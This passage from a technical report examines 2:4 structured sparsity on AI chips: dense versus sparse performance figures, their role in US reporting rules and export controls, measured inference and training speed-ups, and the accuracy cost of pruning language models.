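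### Qualcomm's case for dense figures

Unlike NVIDIA's older pages, Qualcomm usually gives dense figures for its AI hardware, measured in TOPS (trillions of operations per second). In Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS*, Vinesh Sukumar, a vice president at the company, argues that the dense figure represents "the true hardware performance" because it reflects the number of multiply-add units in the chip.

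Sukumar also objects to sparsity itself because it tends to reduce accuracy, takes extra work in training, and complicates the hardware, the software and the developer's job. He prefers quantization, which stores every value with fewer bits, and cites a Qualcomm research paper in support.

Qualcomm has a commercial interest here. It sells quantization tools and chips rated in dense TOPS, while a rival that prints sparse figures can advertise twice the number for the same arithmetic hardware. Qualcomm's point about multiply-add units holds regardless, but its claim about accuracy depends more on the case, as the differing results from Mishra and colleagues' retrained networks and Qin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B show.

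A dense figure doesn't measure real speed either, as Sukumar acknowledges. He gives the example of a Qualcomm car chip with 100 TOPS that performs up to 30% more inferences per second than a competitor's chip with 138 TOPS. The comparison uses proprietary models and partly estimated figures for the competitor. He also doesn't say whether the 138 TOPS is dense or sparse, though he recommends checking that distinction.

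### From exaflops back to chips

Supercomputer owners often advertise a total in "AI exaflops", which also depends on the peak figure used for each chip. One exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s. Dividing the total by the number of chips usually shows which peak they used.

Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, and its operators rate it at just over 21 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits. That is about 3.9 PFLOP/s per chip. The graphics processor in a Grace Hopper has the same peaks as the H100 SXM, 3.958 PFLOP/s sparse and 1.979 dense at 8 bits, and

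5,448 × 3.958 PFLOP/s ≈ 21.6 exaFLOP/s

The total is therefore a sparse peak. With dense matrices, the machine's peak is about 10.8 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision and 5.4 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit, the latter a quarter of the advertised figure.

NVIDIA now publishes similar totals for "AI factories", its name for data centers that run AI. It rates a 100-megawatt one with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 zettaFLOP/s (2,000 exaFLOP/s) for inference. That is 50 PFLOP/s per chip, the sparse 4-bit peak. The same page gives 1,400 exaFLOP/s for 4-bit training and 160 at 16 bits. The largest of these totals is 12.5 times the smallest, mostly because of precision, so a total in exaflops is of little use without both the precision and the kind of peak.

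### The 2024 proposal on computing clusters

Regulators setting a limit in operations per second have the same problem. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large AI models and on the computer clusters that could train them. It set the threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second but did not mention sparsity.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security filled that gap in a rule it proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to report quarterly on any cluster with machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". The bureau specified in a note that a multiply-add counts as two operations. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time.

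The wording ruled out the sparse peak, but it didn't specify a precision. Operations could be "integer or floating-point", with any number of bits. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold therefore varies widely:

| Peak used | H100s (SXM) to reach 10²⁰ | Rubins to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit dense | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 16-bit sparse | 50,500 | – |
| 8-bit dense | 50,500 | 5,700 |
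| 8-bit sparse | 25,300 | – |
| 4-bit dense | – | 2,900 |
| 4-bit sparse | – | 2,000 |

For the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits raises the peak figure as much as going from dense to sparse. Precision matters far more for Rubin, where about 40 racks would reach the threshold if 4-bit training counts, compared with nearly 350 at 16 bits. The term "theoretical maximum" suggests using the lowest precision that works for training, but companies could have disagreed about which precision that was.

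The proposal had a second threshold, for any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau did not add "without sparsity" to this one, so if a company trained a model with 2:4 sparsity, it would have been unclear whether to count the operations that the chips skipped.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), did not take effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the proposal.

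### The export-control metric

The export controls on AI chips did take effect, and they handle both sparsity and precision. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Department's control list, as the department revised it in October 2023, rates a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak in trillions of multiply-adds per second. The factor of 2 follows the data-sheet convention, so TPP is the peak in TFLOP/s or TOPS multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

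Multiplying by the bit length cancels most of the advantage of low precision. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). Under the 2024 proposal, its rate at 8 bits would have been twice its rate at 16 bits.

Under the technical notes to the entry, the TPP of a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices is its value for dense ones. Without this rule, the TPP would be based on the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That would have doubled the H100's TPP, because its data sheet lists only sparse peaks.

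| Chip | Dense peak × bits | TPP | TPP if sparse peaks counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,736 |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 9,984 |
| H100 (SXM) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 31,664 |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 | 72,000 |
| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 200,000 |

The 2023 revision put chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most restricted category. The A100 and the chips listed below it in the table exceed that limit with either the dense or the sparse peak.

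The choice between dense and sparse figures matters for the H20, a slower variant of the H100 that NVIDIA designed for sale in China. The revised rules' second category begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's dense score is 32 points below that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, is 3.2 or more. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter design as the H100, so its density is 2.9, which is also below the threshold.

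If the rules had used the sparse peak, the H20 would have scored 4,736. That would have put it well inside the second category and just below the 4,800 threshold for the most restricted one, and exports to China would have needed a license or an official notification under an exception. The 2023 performance thresholds did not cover the H20 only because the rules use the dense peak. But in April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA directly that the H20 would need a license for China, without changing how the rules measured the chip.

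## Measured speed-ups from 2:4 kernels and pruned models

A single large matrix multiplication typically runs 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast with 2:4 sparsity as without it, short of the advertised factor of two. A whole model speeds up less because it also runs operations that sparsity doesn't accelerate. Pruning can also make the model much less accurate.

### Single matrix multiplications

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Engineers measure the speed-up from sparsity by timing a dense and a sparse kernel on matrices of the same size and dividing the dense time by the sparse time.

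In February 2026, AMD published Huang and Liao's *Unlocking Sparse Acceleration on AMD GPUs with hipSPARSELt*, which reports that AMD's library for 2:4 sparsity is about 1.3 times as fast as its dense library on the MI300 chip. The tests used 16-bit numbers and large matrices, with one or two of the three dimensions fixed at 10,240.

*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports independent timings of individual Tensor Core instructions on NVIDIA chips. On the RTX 4090, a gaming card, sparse instructions reach up to twice the dense throughput. On the H800, a variant of the H100, they average 1.42 times the dense throughput. However, the H800 test used an older type of instruction that reaches 63% of the chip's peak on average, so newer instructions may do better.

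*SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) timed complete multiplications of square matrices on several chips, in dense and sparse versions, using the fastest available algorithm for each. The table shows sparse speed divided by dense speed, so values below 1 are slowdowns.

| Chip and number format | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit (BF16) | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.71 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
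| A100, 8-bit integer | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 2.06 | 2.19 | 2.18 |
| H100, 16-bit (BF16) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| H100, 8-bit float | 0.82 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| B200, 16-bit (BF16) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| B200, 8-bit float | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.72 | 1.85 |

The A100's integer speed-ups exceed 2, the most that skipping half the multiplications can achieve by itself, partly because the dense baseline is slow. The dense kernel's time for the largest matrices works out to about 350 trillion operations per second, or 56% of the chip's dense peak. The effect is far larger for 8-bit integers on the B200, where the measured speed-up reaches 6.5. Shao and colleagues attribute this to NVIDIA's dense integer kernel, which is not yet well optimized for that chip.

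They also found that 4-bit sparse multiplication on the B200 was slower than dense for all matrix sizes from 2,048 up. These results look unreliable, because the dense time they report for the largest matrices implies 12.9 PFLOP/s, well above the chip's dense 4-bit peak of 9 PFLOP/s.

A sparse kernel can also show a good speed-up over the dense one and still run well below peak. In the A100's 16-bit test at size 16,384, the dense kernel ran at about 231 TFLOP/s. The sparse kernel was 1.22 times as fast, or about 282 TFLOP/s in dense-equivalent operations. That is less than half the sparse peak of 624 TFLOP/s and below the dense peak of 312 TFLOP/s.

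Square matrices are convenient for testing, but the layers of a language model have other shapes. Qin timed those of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and found these median speed-ups:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit float | 4-bit float |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 1.63 | 1.65 | – |
| H100 | 1.44 | 1.42 | – |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.40 |

These may be slightly generous, because Qin searched for the fastest sparse algorithm but used the library's default choice for the dense one.

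Qin also compared 2:4 sparsity with its main alternative, lower precision. In the tests, dense 8-bit kernels were faster than sparse 16-bit ones on all three chips, by 35% on the H100, even though data sheets list the same peak throughput for both. The 8-bit versions were also more accurate. An engineer who can still lower the precision therefore has little reason to prune first.

### Why the speed-up falls short

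Multiplying small matrices takes too little arithmetic for sparsity to speed it up. On the B200, Shao and colleagues' dense 8-bit kernel takes 6.0 microseconds to multiply two 64×64 matrices and 5.6 microseconds for two 1,024×1,024 matrices, although the second product needs 4,096 times as much arithmetic. At these sizes, fixed overhead such as starting the kernel takes up nearly all the run time, so skipping multiplications saves almost no time. The sparse kernel has slightly more overhead, so it is slower overall.

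Pruning to 2:4 sparsity can make a whole model slower. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) tested a pruned version of DeiT-B, an image model with much narrower layers than a large language model. The pruned model ran at 0.8 times its dense speed on an A100 and 0.5 times on an H100. The paper attributes the slowdown to the layer sizes.

Memory bandwidth also limits the speed-up. When loading weights from memory is the bottleneck, the speed-up depends only on how much smaller the weights become. The 2:4 format keeps two of every four weights and stores a 2-bit index for each, so a group of four shrinks from 64 bits to 36 with 16-bit weights, and from 32 bits to 20 with 8-bit weights. Even with a perfect kernel, the speed-up therefore cannot exceed 1.78 for 16-bit weights or 1.6 for 8-bit weights.

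Power can also limit the gain. According to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture*, the power limit on the H800's expansion-card version can lower its clock rate. Sparse instructions do as much arithmetic per cycle as dense ones, so they are unlikely to leave spare power for a faster clock. None of these benchmarks measures how much of the shortfall is due to power.

The indices add little work for weights, which software compresses in advance, but they can add a lot for activations. Qin tested this on the H100 with the weights that attention assigns to pairs of tokens, for texts of 16,384 tokens. The sparse multiplication alone was 1.73 times as fast as the dense one, but with pruning and compression included, it ran at 0.38 times the dense speed. Rubin's hardware for compressing activations is meant to remove this overhead.

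### From one multiplication to a whole model

A language model also spends time on attention, on moving data and on many smaller operations that 2:4 pruning of the weights does not speed up. Let f be the share of the dense model's running time spent in the multiplications that become sparse, and s their speed-up. If the dense model takes one unit of time, the sparse one takes (1 − f) for the unchanged work and f/s for the rest, so

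whole-model speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.6 and s = 1.6, the new time is 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775, so the model runs 1.29 times as fast. With the full twofold speed-up, s = 2, it would run only 1.43 times as fast. The formula also applies to training, where fewer of the multiplications can be sparse.

In an early example, the developers of the machine-learning library PyTorch reported a speed-up of about 10% from applying 2:4 sparsity to Segment Anything, Meta's model for outlining objects in images. At s = 1.6, this would correspond to f = 0.24.

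To measure the effect on a current workload, Qin ran Llama-3.1-8B and its pruned version, Sparse-Llama, on one H100 using vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models.

| Version | Weights (GiB) | Reading prompts (tokens/s) | Generating, 1 request (tokens/s) | Generating, 64 requests (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 15.0 | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 9.3 | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 |
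| Dense, 8-bit | 8.5 | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 |
| 2:4, 8-bit | 6.1 | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 |

At 8 bits, sparsity made the model 27% faster at reading prompts. The gain came from the sparse kernels, since it disappeared when Qin ran the same pruned weights with dense kernels. If the sparse kernels matched the 1.42-fold speed-up that Qin measured for single layers, the formula implies that the pruned layers took up about 70% of the dense model's time.

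At 16 bits, sparsity did not speed up prompt processing, although the H100 can run these layers 1.44 times as fast with it. The gain was lost because vLLM's 16-bit sparse kernels were much slower than NVIDIA's own library.

### Generating one token at a time

A language model reads a prompt in parallel, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones. For a single request, memory therefore limits the speed of generation, as in NVIDIA's example of a layer that processes a single input.

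The dense 16-bit model in Qin's test runs at 136 tokens per second. At that rate, the chip reads about 2.2 trillion bytes of weights per second, roughly two-thirds of what an H100's memory can deliver. The arithmetic on those weights comes to about 2.2 TFLOP/s, only 0.2% of the dense peak, so doubling the peak would not make the model run faster.

Smaller weights helped the 8-bit pruned model, which generated tokens 1.18 times as fast as the dense one. It takes up 28% less memory, which would allow a speed-up of up to 1.39 times. The 16-bit pruned model takes up 38% less memory but was 15% slower than the dense one for a single request.

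The result also depends on the chip. In Qin's tests of single layers with 16 or 128 tokens, 16-bit sparse kernels were 1.72 times as fast as dense ones on the L40S, close to the limit of 1.78 for memory-bound work, but only 0.77 times as fast on the H100. Serving many requests together lets them share each fetched weight, so speed is limited less by memory and more by arithmetic. With 64 requests, the 8-bit pruned model was still 16% faster.

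### Accuracy without and with retraining

These speed-ups are useful only if the pruned model still works. Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of the GSM8K mathematics problems before 2:4 pruning and 3% after pruning without retraining.

Larger models can do better, depending on the pruning method. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) pruned two open models with more than 30 billion parameters each, Qwen3-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, and tested them on competition mathematics, science questions, instruction following and programming. With SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, the average score fell from 71.7 to 60.3 for Qwen3-32B and from 73.9 to 65.2 for Seed-OSS-36B. Programming scores fell most, from about 60 to about 44 for both models. With Wanda, a simpler method that makes no such adjustment, the averages fell to 19.0 and 9.9 respectively.

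Size may not be the only reason pruning harmed these models less than Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues pruned only the MLP blocks, the part of each transformer layer that processes tokens separately, and left the attention weights dense. They also guided the pruning with long examples of reasoning, which resemble the tests.

Shao and colleagues report that a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 54.0% on reasoning tests when dense but 15.3% with 2:4 sparsity, even after fine-tuning under the same training settings. When they removed only two weights in every eight, it scored 51.6%.

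Longer retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost to pruning, as Sparse-Llama's results on GSM8K show. Sparse-Llama was retrained on 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. But GSM8K is a fairly easy test, and progress on it can stall. In Qin's shorter run, the score rose quickly over the first 250 million tokens and then stayed near 30% up to 1 billion.

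### Pruning less than half

If removing half the weights harms a model too much, one option is to remove fewer and still use the sparse hardware. Shao and colleagues designed SlideSparse to do this when two weights in every eight are removed. It rewrites each group of eight as three overlapping groups of four and divides the six remaining weights among them, so that no group holds more than two. It also copies the activations to match, which turns eight terms into 12. The hardware processes these 12 at twice the dense rate, so they take as long as six dense terms, and the maximum speed-up is 8/6, or 1.33.

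SlideSparse reached that limit when Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, processed prompts on an A100 with 8-bit integers. On newer chips, the copying cancels much of the time saved. Lee and colleagues report that SlideSparse's best speed-up for generating text on a B200 with 8-bit floats was only 1.04.

Their own design, Spense, avoids the copying by splitting each MLP weight matrix into a dense region and a 2:4 region. Existing dense kernels process the first region, and existing sparse kernels process the second. If the two regions are equal in size, a quarter of the MLP weights are zero.

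SpenseGPT+, the stronger version of the method, estimates how much error pruning each of the MLP's internal units would cause, keeps the most sensitive units dense, and then moves them to the end of the matrix. SparseGPT prunes from left to right and can correct errors only by changing weights farther to the right, so the dense weights at the end absorb errors from the whole sparse region. When Lee and colleagues left the dense units in their original positions during pruning, Qwen3-32B's average score was 28.5 instead of 70.8.

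| Average score on four tests | Qwen3-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| SpenseGPT+, 25% of MLP weights removed | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| SpenseGPT+, 37.5% removed | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed (2:4 throughout) | 60.3 | 65.2 |

With half of the MLP weights in the 2:4 pattern, and so a quarter of them removed, the models generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as the dense versions. The tests used vLLM on B200s at 8 bits, with 32 requests at a time. Even if the sparse half ran twice as fast, the MLP blocks would run only 1.33 times as fast, so 1.2 for the whole model is a good result. Pruning took about two hours on one chip and needed no retraining. Accuracy fell by about one point, and the maximum possible speed-up is lower than with full 2:4 sparsity.

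### Support in serving software

In December 2024, Red Hat (2024) announced 8-bit versions of Sparse-Llama, together with custom sparse kernels built into vLLM. Anyone could then run a 2:4 model in standard serving software.

vLLM's maintainers have since removed this support. According to Qin's account of the changes, they deleted the sparse kernels for 4-bit weights in January 2026 and the remaining 2:4 code in March, with effect from version 0.19.0. The companion tool for preparing compressed models, LLM Compressor, also dropped the format. Its documentation, vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, says that the reason was a "lack of hardware support and user interest".

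The maintainers give no usage figures. Their reference to hardware is puzzling, because every generation of NVIDIA data-center chips from the A100 on has supported structured sparsity, and AMD promoted its own 2:4 library only a month before the March removal. The lack of interest is easier to understand, since most users could get a larger speed-up from lower precision without retraining.

Researchers can still add their own sparse kernels to vLLM, as Shao and colleagues did for SlideSparse. But the 27% gain that Qin measured relied on code that is no longer in vLLM, so users who want that gain must run an older version or maintain the kernels themselves.

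## Training models with 2:4 sparsity

Measured speed-ups for training a whole model with 2:4 sparsity range from about 1.06 to 1.25 times. The higher figures published in 2026 are projections from timings of single matrix multiplications. Training is harder to speed up than inference because the weights keep changing, and because each layer needs three matrix multiplications and 2:4 weights directly speed up only one of them.

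### A changing mask and three products

NVIDIA's prune-and-retrain recipe doubles the training time, so it saves time only when the finished model runs. To shorten training, the training run has to use sparse matrix products from near the start, when the weights are still almost random and their sizes do not show which ones matter. According to PyTorch's *Accelerating Neural Network Training with Semi-Structured (2:4) Sparsity* (2024), fixing the mask at that stage significantly reduces accuracy. Most methods therefore update the mask as the weights change.

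The program then has to prune and compress the weights repeatedly during training, which takes time. On an A100, one matrix multiplication in an image model took 538 microseconds with the dense kernel and 387 with the sparse one, so sparsity would save time only if pruning and compression took less than 151 microseconds. NVIDIA's library took 380 microseconds for compression alone. PyTorch's developers wrote a kernel that does both in 36 microseconds, which made the complete operation 1.27 times as fast as the dense multiplication.

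The other difficulty is that the groups of four must run along the dimension that the product sums over, which is different in each of the three products:

| Step | Product | Sums over | Matrix that could be sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | XW | The layer's inputs | Weights or activations |
| Input gradient | GWᵀ | The layer's outputs | Weights or gradients |
| Weight gradient | XᵀG | Tokens | Activations or gradients |

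Training a layer takes one matrix product for the forward pass, one for the input gradient and one for the weight gradient. Weights that fit the 2:4 pattern in the forward pass may not fit it when transposed for the input gradient, and the weight gradient product doesn't use the weights at all. If sparse products ran exactly twice as fast as dense ones, a layer would train 1.2 times as fast with only the forward product sparse, 1.5 times as fast with two sparse products, and twice as fast with all three.

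### Straight-through training

Most methods keep a dense copy of the weights and derive a sparse copy from it. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Prune the dense weights to get the sparse weights.
2. Run the forward and backward passes with the sparse weights and compute the gradient.
3. Use this gradient to update all the dense weights, including those that the mask set to zero.

The last step is an approximation called the straight-through estimator. Pruning has no useful derivative, so the program computes the update as if pruning had changed nothing. Pruned weights therefore still receive updates and can grow and return to the sparse copy later.

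This freedom can also stop training from settling. *S-STE* (Hu, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives an example with two weights, a and b, in which pruning sets the smaller to zero. The goal is to minimize (a − b)², starting from a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 with a step size of 0.25. Without pruning, one step moves both weights to 0.15, where the error is zero. With pruning, the program computes the gradient at a = 0.2 and b = 0, then applies it to the dense weights, which moves them to 0.1 and 0.2. Now b is the larger weight, and the next step moves both back to where they started, so the cycle repeats and the error never falls.

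*Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* addresses this with a method called SR-STE. ("N:M" is the general name for patterns with at most N nonzero values in every M.) *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (2021) adds a term to the update that pulls pruned weights toward zero:

new weight = weight − step size × (gradient + λ × weight)

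The extra term, λ × weight, applies only to weights that the mask has removed. It makes them less likely to return, so the mask changes less often.

*Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to transformers. The paper tracks the flip rate, the share of the mask that changes in one training step. In normal dense training, with a mask computed at each step only for measurement, the flip rate rises early and then falls toward zero, but with plain straight-through training it stays high. On a small translation model, the validation loss (the prediction error on text held out from training) was 3.98 with dense training, 4.16 with plain straight-through training, and 4.03 with the best value of λ.

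They also moved the pull earlier in the update, adding it before Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. This makes the pull stronger for weights with small gradients, which are the most likely to alternate between being kept and pruned.

The best λ ranged from 0.000001 to 0.002 across Hu and colleagues' models, and trying many values in full training runs would take more time than sparsity saves. They instead test candidates in short runs and look for a flip rate between 60% and 95% of the dense model's.

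### A smoother way to prune

Hu, Zhu and Chen trace the instability to the pruning function, whose output jumps when a pruned weight overtakes a kept one in magnitude. For example, ordinary pruning turns the group (5, 1, −3.9, 4) into (5, 0, 0, 4), but if the third weight moves to −4.1, the result becomes (5, 0, −4.1, 0). A change of 0.2 in one weight has changed two of the weights that the network uses by about 4 each, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

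Their method, S-STE, removes the jump by shrinking the surviving weights. It moves every weight in the group toward zero by the larger of the two values to be pruned, stopping at zero. The first group becomes (1.1, 0, 0, 0.1) and the second (1, 0, −0.1, 0). A weight is therefore almost zero when it enters or leaves the mask.

Shrinking makes the weights too small overall, so S-STE multiplies the result by a constant. It sets this constant at the first step to minimize the squared difference from the dense weights, and keeps it fixed. Recomputing it during training raised the flip rate again. With the fixed constant, the flip rate closely followed that of a dense model, and there was no λ to tune.

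### Masks that work in both directions

Speeding up the input gradient as well requires weights that fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns. *Accelerated Sparse Neural Training* (2021) proposed transposable masks, which meet this requirement by keeping two weights in each row and two in each column of every 4×4 block.

Only 90 of the 1,296 ways to keep two weights in each row of a 4×4 block also keep two in each column. With fewer masks to choose from, the program more often has to discard large weights, and *Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* (2023) found that an image network lost accuracy as a result. The paper instead uses separate masks for the forward and backward passes.

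Finding the best mask also takes time. Hu and colleagues score all 90 masks for each block with an operation that GPUs perform quickly, which makes the search up to about five times as fast as the earlier one. They also update the masks only every 40 steps, since few entries change in between. As a shortcut, PyTorch's kernel goes through a block's weights from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless its row or column already has two. This sometimes leaves seven weights in a block instead of eight.

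Larger groups would relax the restriction. *TSENOR* (Meng, Makni and Mazumder, 2025) describes a search that handles models with billions of parameters and groups of any size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model pruned to keep 16 of every 32 weights in both directions outperformed a version with an ordinary 2:4 pattern, which holds in only one direction. But the model was pruned after training, and NVIDIA's hardware has no 16:32 format, so the pattern would not speed up training on current chips.

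### Sparse gradients

One option for the weight gradient is to prune G, the matrix of gradients arriving from the next layer. Always removing the smallest values would push every update in the same wrong direction, and the errors would add up over thousands of steps. *Minimum Variance Unbiased N:M Sparsity for the Neural Gradients* (2022) therefore chooses which values to remove at random, in a way that preserves the average.

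For example, suppose the method keeps one of every two values. Given 3 and 1, it keeps the first with probability ¾ and the second with probability ¼, and it sets the kept value to 4. On average, the first position receives ¾ × 4 = 3 and the second ¼ × 4 = 1, which match the original values. Other probabilities can also preserve the average, but these add the least random noise.

The noise slightly reduces accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained a version of BERT, pruning the gradients raised the loss from 2.090 to 2.097. Hu, Zhu and Chen found that it raised the loss of a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters from 3.433 to 3.448 after a short run of 4,000 steps. Applying the same random pruning to the weights when computing the input gradient raised the loss more, to 3.464, so S-STE keeps that multiplication dense.

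### Results from 2024

Earlier work had mostly simulated sparse training by setting weights to zero and multiplying them on dense hardware. Hu and colleagues reported the first speed-up for training transformers on sparse hardware. They made all three matrix products sparse in the MLP blocks, left attention dense, and trained without sparsity for the last sixth of the run to recover accuracy. On one RTX 3090, a gaming card, the forward and backward passes of GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters ran 1.18 to 1.21 times as fast as dense ones. If these timings include only sparse steps, the dense last sixth would reduce a 1.2-fold speed-up to about 1.16 over the whole run.

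S-STE keeps the weights sparse through the end of training, so the finished model can also run faster. The table compares the validation losses of GPT-2 models trained with each method.

| GPT-2 parameters | Dense | Hu and colleagues, last sixth dense | S-STE, sparse throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.907 | 2.952 | 2.984 |
| 350 million | 2.618 | 2.688 | 2.713 |
| 774 million | 2.493 | 2.564 | 2.547 |
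| 1.56 billion | 2.399 | 2.489 | – |

Neither method matched the loss of the dense models. For the method that finishes with dense training, the gap doubled from 0.045 for the smallest model to 0.090 for the largest. Both papers emphasize that the sparse models did about as well as the dense ones on language-understanding tests. For example, after further training on a question-answering test, the 774-million-parameter S-STE model scored 85.5 and the dense one 84.9. Those tests are less sensitive than the loss to small differences, and some of the reported averages vary by about a point between runs.

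Hu and colleagues also trained a dense BERT with half-width MLP blocks, which need about as many operations as full-width 2:4 blocks. Many papers on sparse training leave out this comparison. The half-width model averaged 77.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, slightly ahead of two earlier sparse-training methods at 77.7. Their method reached 79.6 and the full dense model 79.8. Part of their method's lead may come from training densely for the last sixth of the run, which produces a full-size dense model.

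For S-STE, Hu, Zhu and Chen calculate a theoretical threefold speed-up. A factor of 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and sparsity would contribute the other factor of 1.5, since two of the three products are sparse. They could not demonstrate this on an H100, where NVIDIA's 8-bit sparse kernel reached 1,900 TFLOP/s and the dense kernel 1,500, a ratio of 1.27. They instead used 16-bit numbers on an RTX 3090 and measured speed-ups of 1.32 for an MLP block and 1.18 for the whole network.

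In PyTorch's experiment, sparsity sped up individual layers much more than the full training run. Sparse linear layers in the MLP blocks of ViT-L, an image model with about 300 million parameters, ran 1.3 times as fast as dense ones over the forward and backward passes on an A100. Training the model on four A100s, with sparsity for 70% of the 125,000 steps, took only 6% less time than dense training. Image-classification accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 82.8% for dense training, and fell to 82.3% when the model stayed sparse for the entire run. The developers thought 2:4 sparsity "degrades accuracy too much" for language models.

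In September 2024, Hu, Zhu and Chen wrote that "N:M sparsity is not yet used to accelerate pre-training". They attributed this to the accuracy gap and the difficulty of tuning λ. They must have meant practical use, since several groups, including theirs, had already run experiments. They cite no survey of developers, so the statement is their own judgment of the field.

### Fixed masks and low-rank adapters

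In *SLoPe*, Mozaffari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid the overhead of a changing mask by choosing one at random before training and keeping it. They argue that changing the mask wastes training on weights that are later pruned. A fixed mask also removes the need for a dense copy of the weights. On models with 2.6 to 66 billion parameters, their method used about two-thirds as much memory as dense training, while Hu and colleagues' method used 15% to 27% more than dense training.

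The forward pass uses the masked weights. For the input gradient, the program prunes the weights a second time, in the other direction, so that the transposed matrix also fits the pattern. Many groups already have two or more zeros in that direction, so this removes only another 9.4% of the original weights. The input gradient therefore uses about 41% of the original weights, compared with 50% in the forward pass. The weight gradient stays dense.

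For the last 1% of training, SLoPe adds low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix as a correction. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 consists of a 4,096×64 matrix and a 64×4,096 matrix, which together contain about 3% as many numbers as the original. The finished model keeps both the sparse weights and the adapters.

Mozaffari and colleagues report that their method, SLoPe, speeds up training by up to 1.25 times. Llama-3-8B trained 1.16 times as fast as its dense version, and OPT-66B 1.20 times as fast. They also timed Hu and colleagues' method on the same models and measured speed-ups of 1.06 to 1.11 times. The theoretical limit for SLoPe's linear layers is 1.5 times, because one of the three matrix products in training remains dense. *Compression Trinity*, Mozaffari's 2026 thesis, still gives 1.25 times as the best result.

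These are real timings, but the large models ran for only 1,000 steps, to measure speed. The quality tests used models with at most 774 million parameters, and the sparse versions consistently had worse perplexity than the dense ones. For BERT-Large, the average GLUE score was 80.2 for the dense model, 77.4 for the sparse one without adapters, and 78.2 with the largest adapters. SLoPe therefore has no result showing both the speed and the accuracy of one large model.

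### Sparse activations

Weights do not become sparse by themselves, so every method so far has to force some of them to zero, whereas activations can contain zeros naturally. Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, use these natural zeros in MLP blocks with squared ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and squares positive ones. About half of its outputs are zero at the start of training. The share quickly rises to between 84% and 98%, depending on the layer, but Haziza and colleagues do not explain why.

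Because so many values are zero, most groups of four already fit the 2:4 pattern. If a group has three or four nonzero values, the program keeps the two largest, which discards only about 1% of the nonzero values. The weights stay dense, so there is no need to select which ones to prune or to keep their masks stable.

An MLP block of this kind has two weight matrices, so its forward and backward passes require six matrix products. Four of them take as input either the sparse activations or their gradients, which are zero in the same places. The other two, the first matrix's forward product and the second matrix's input gradient, remain dense.

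The backward pass needs some care because the weight gradients sum over tokens. Groups of four then consist of the same feature (one column of the activations) for four consecutive tokens. Haziza and colleagues found two problems with this:

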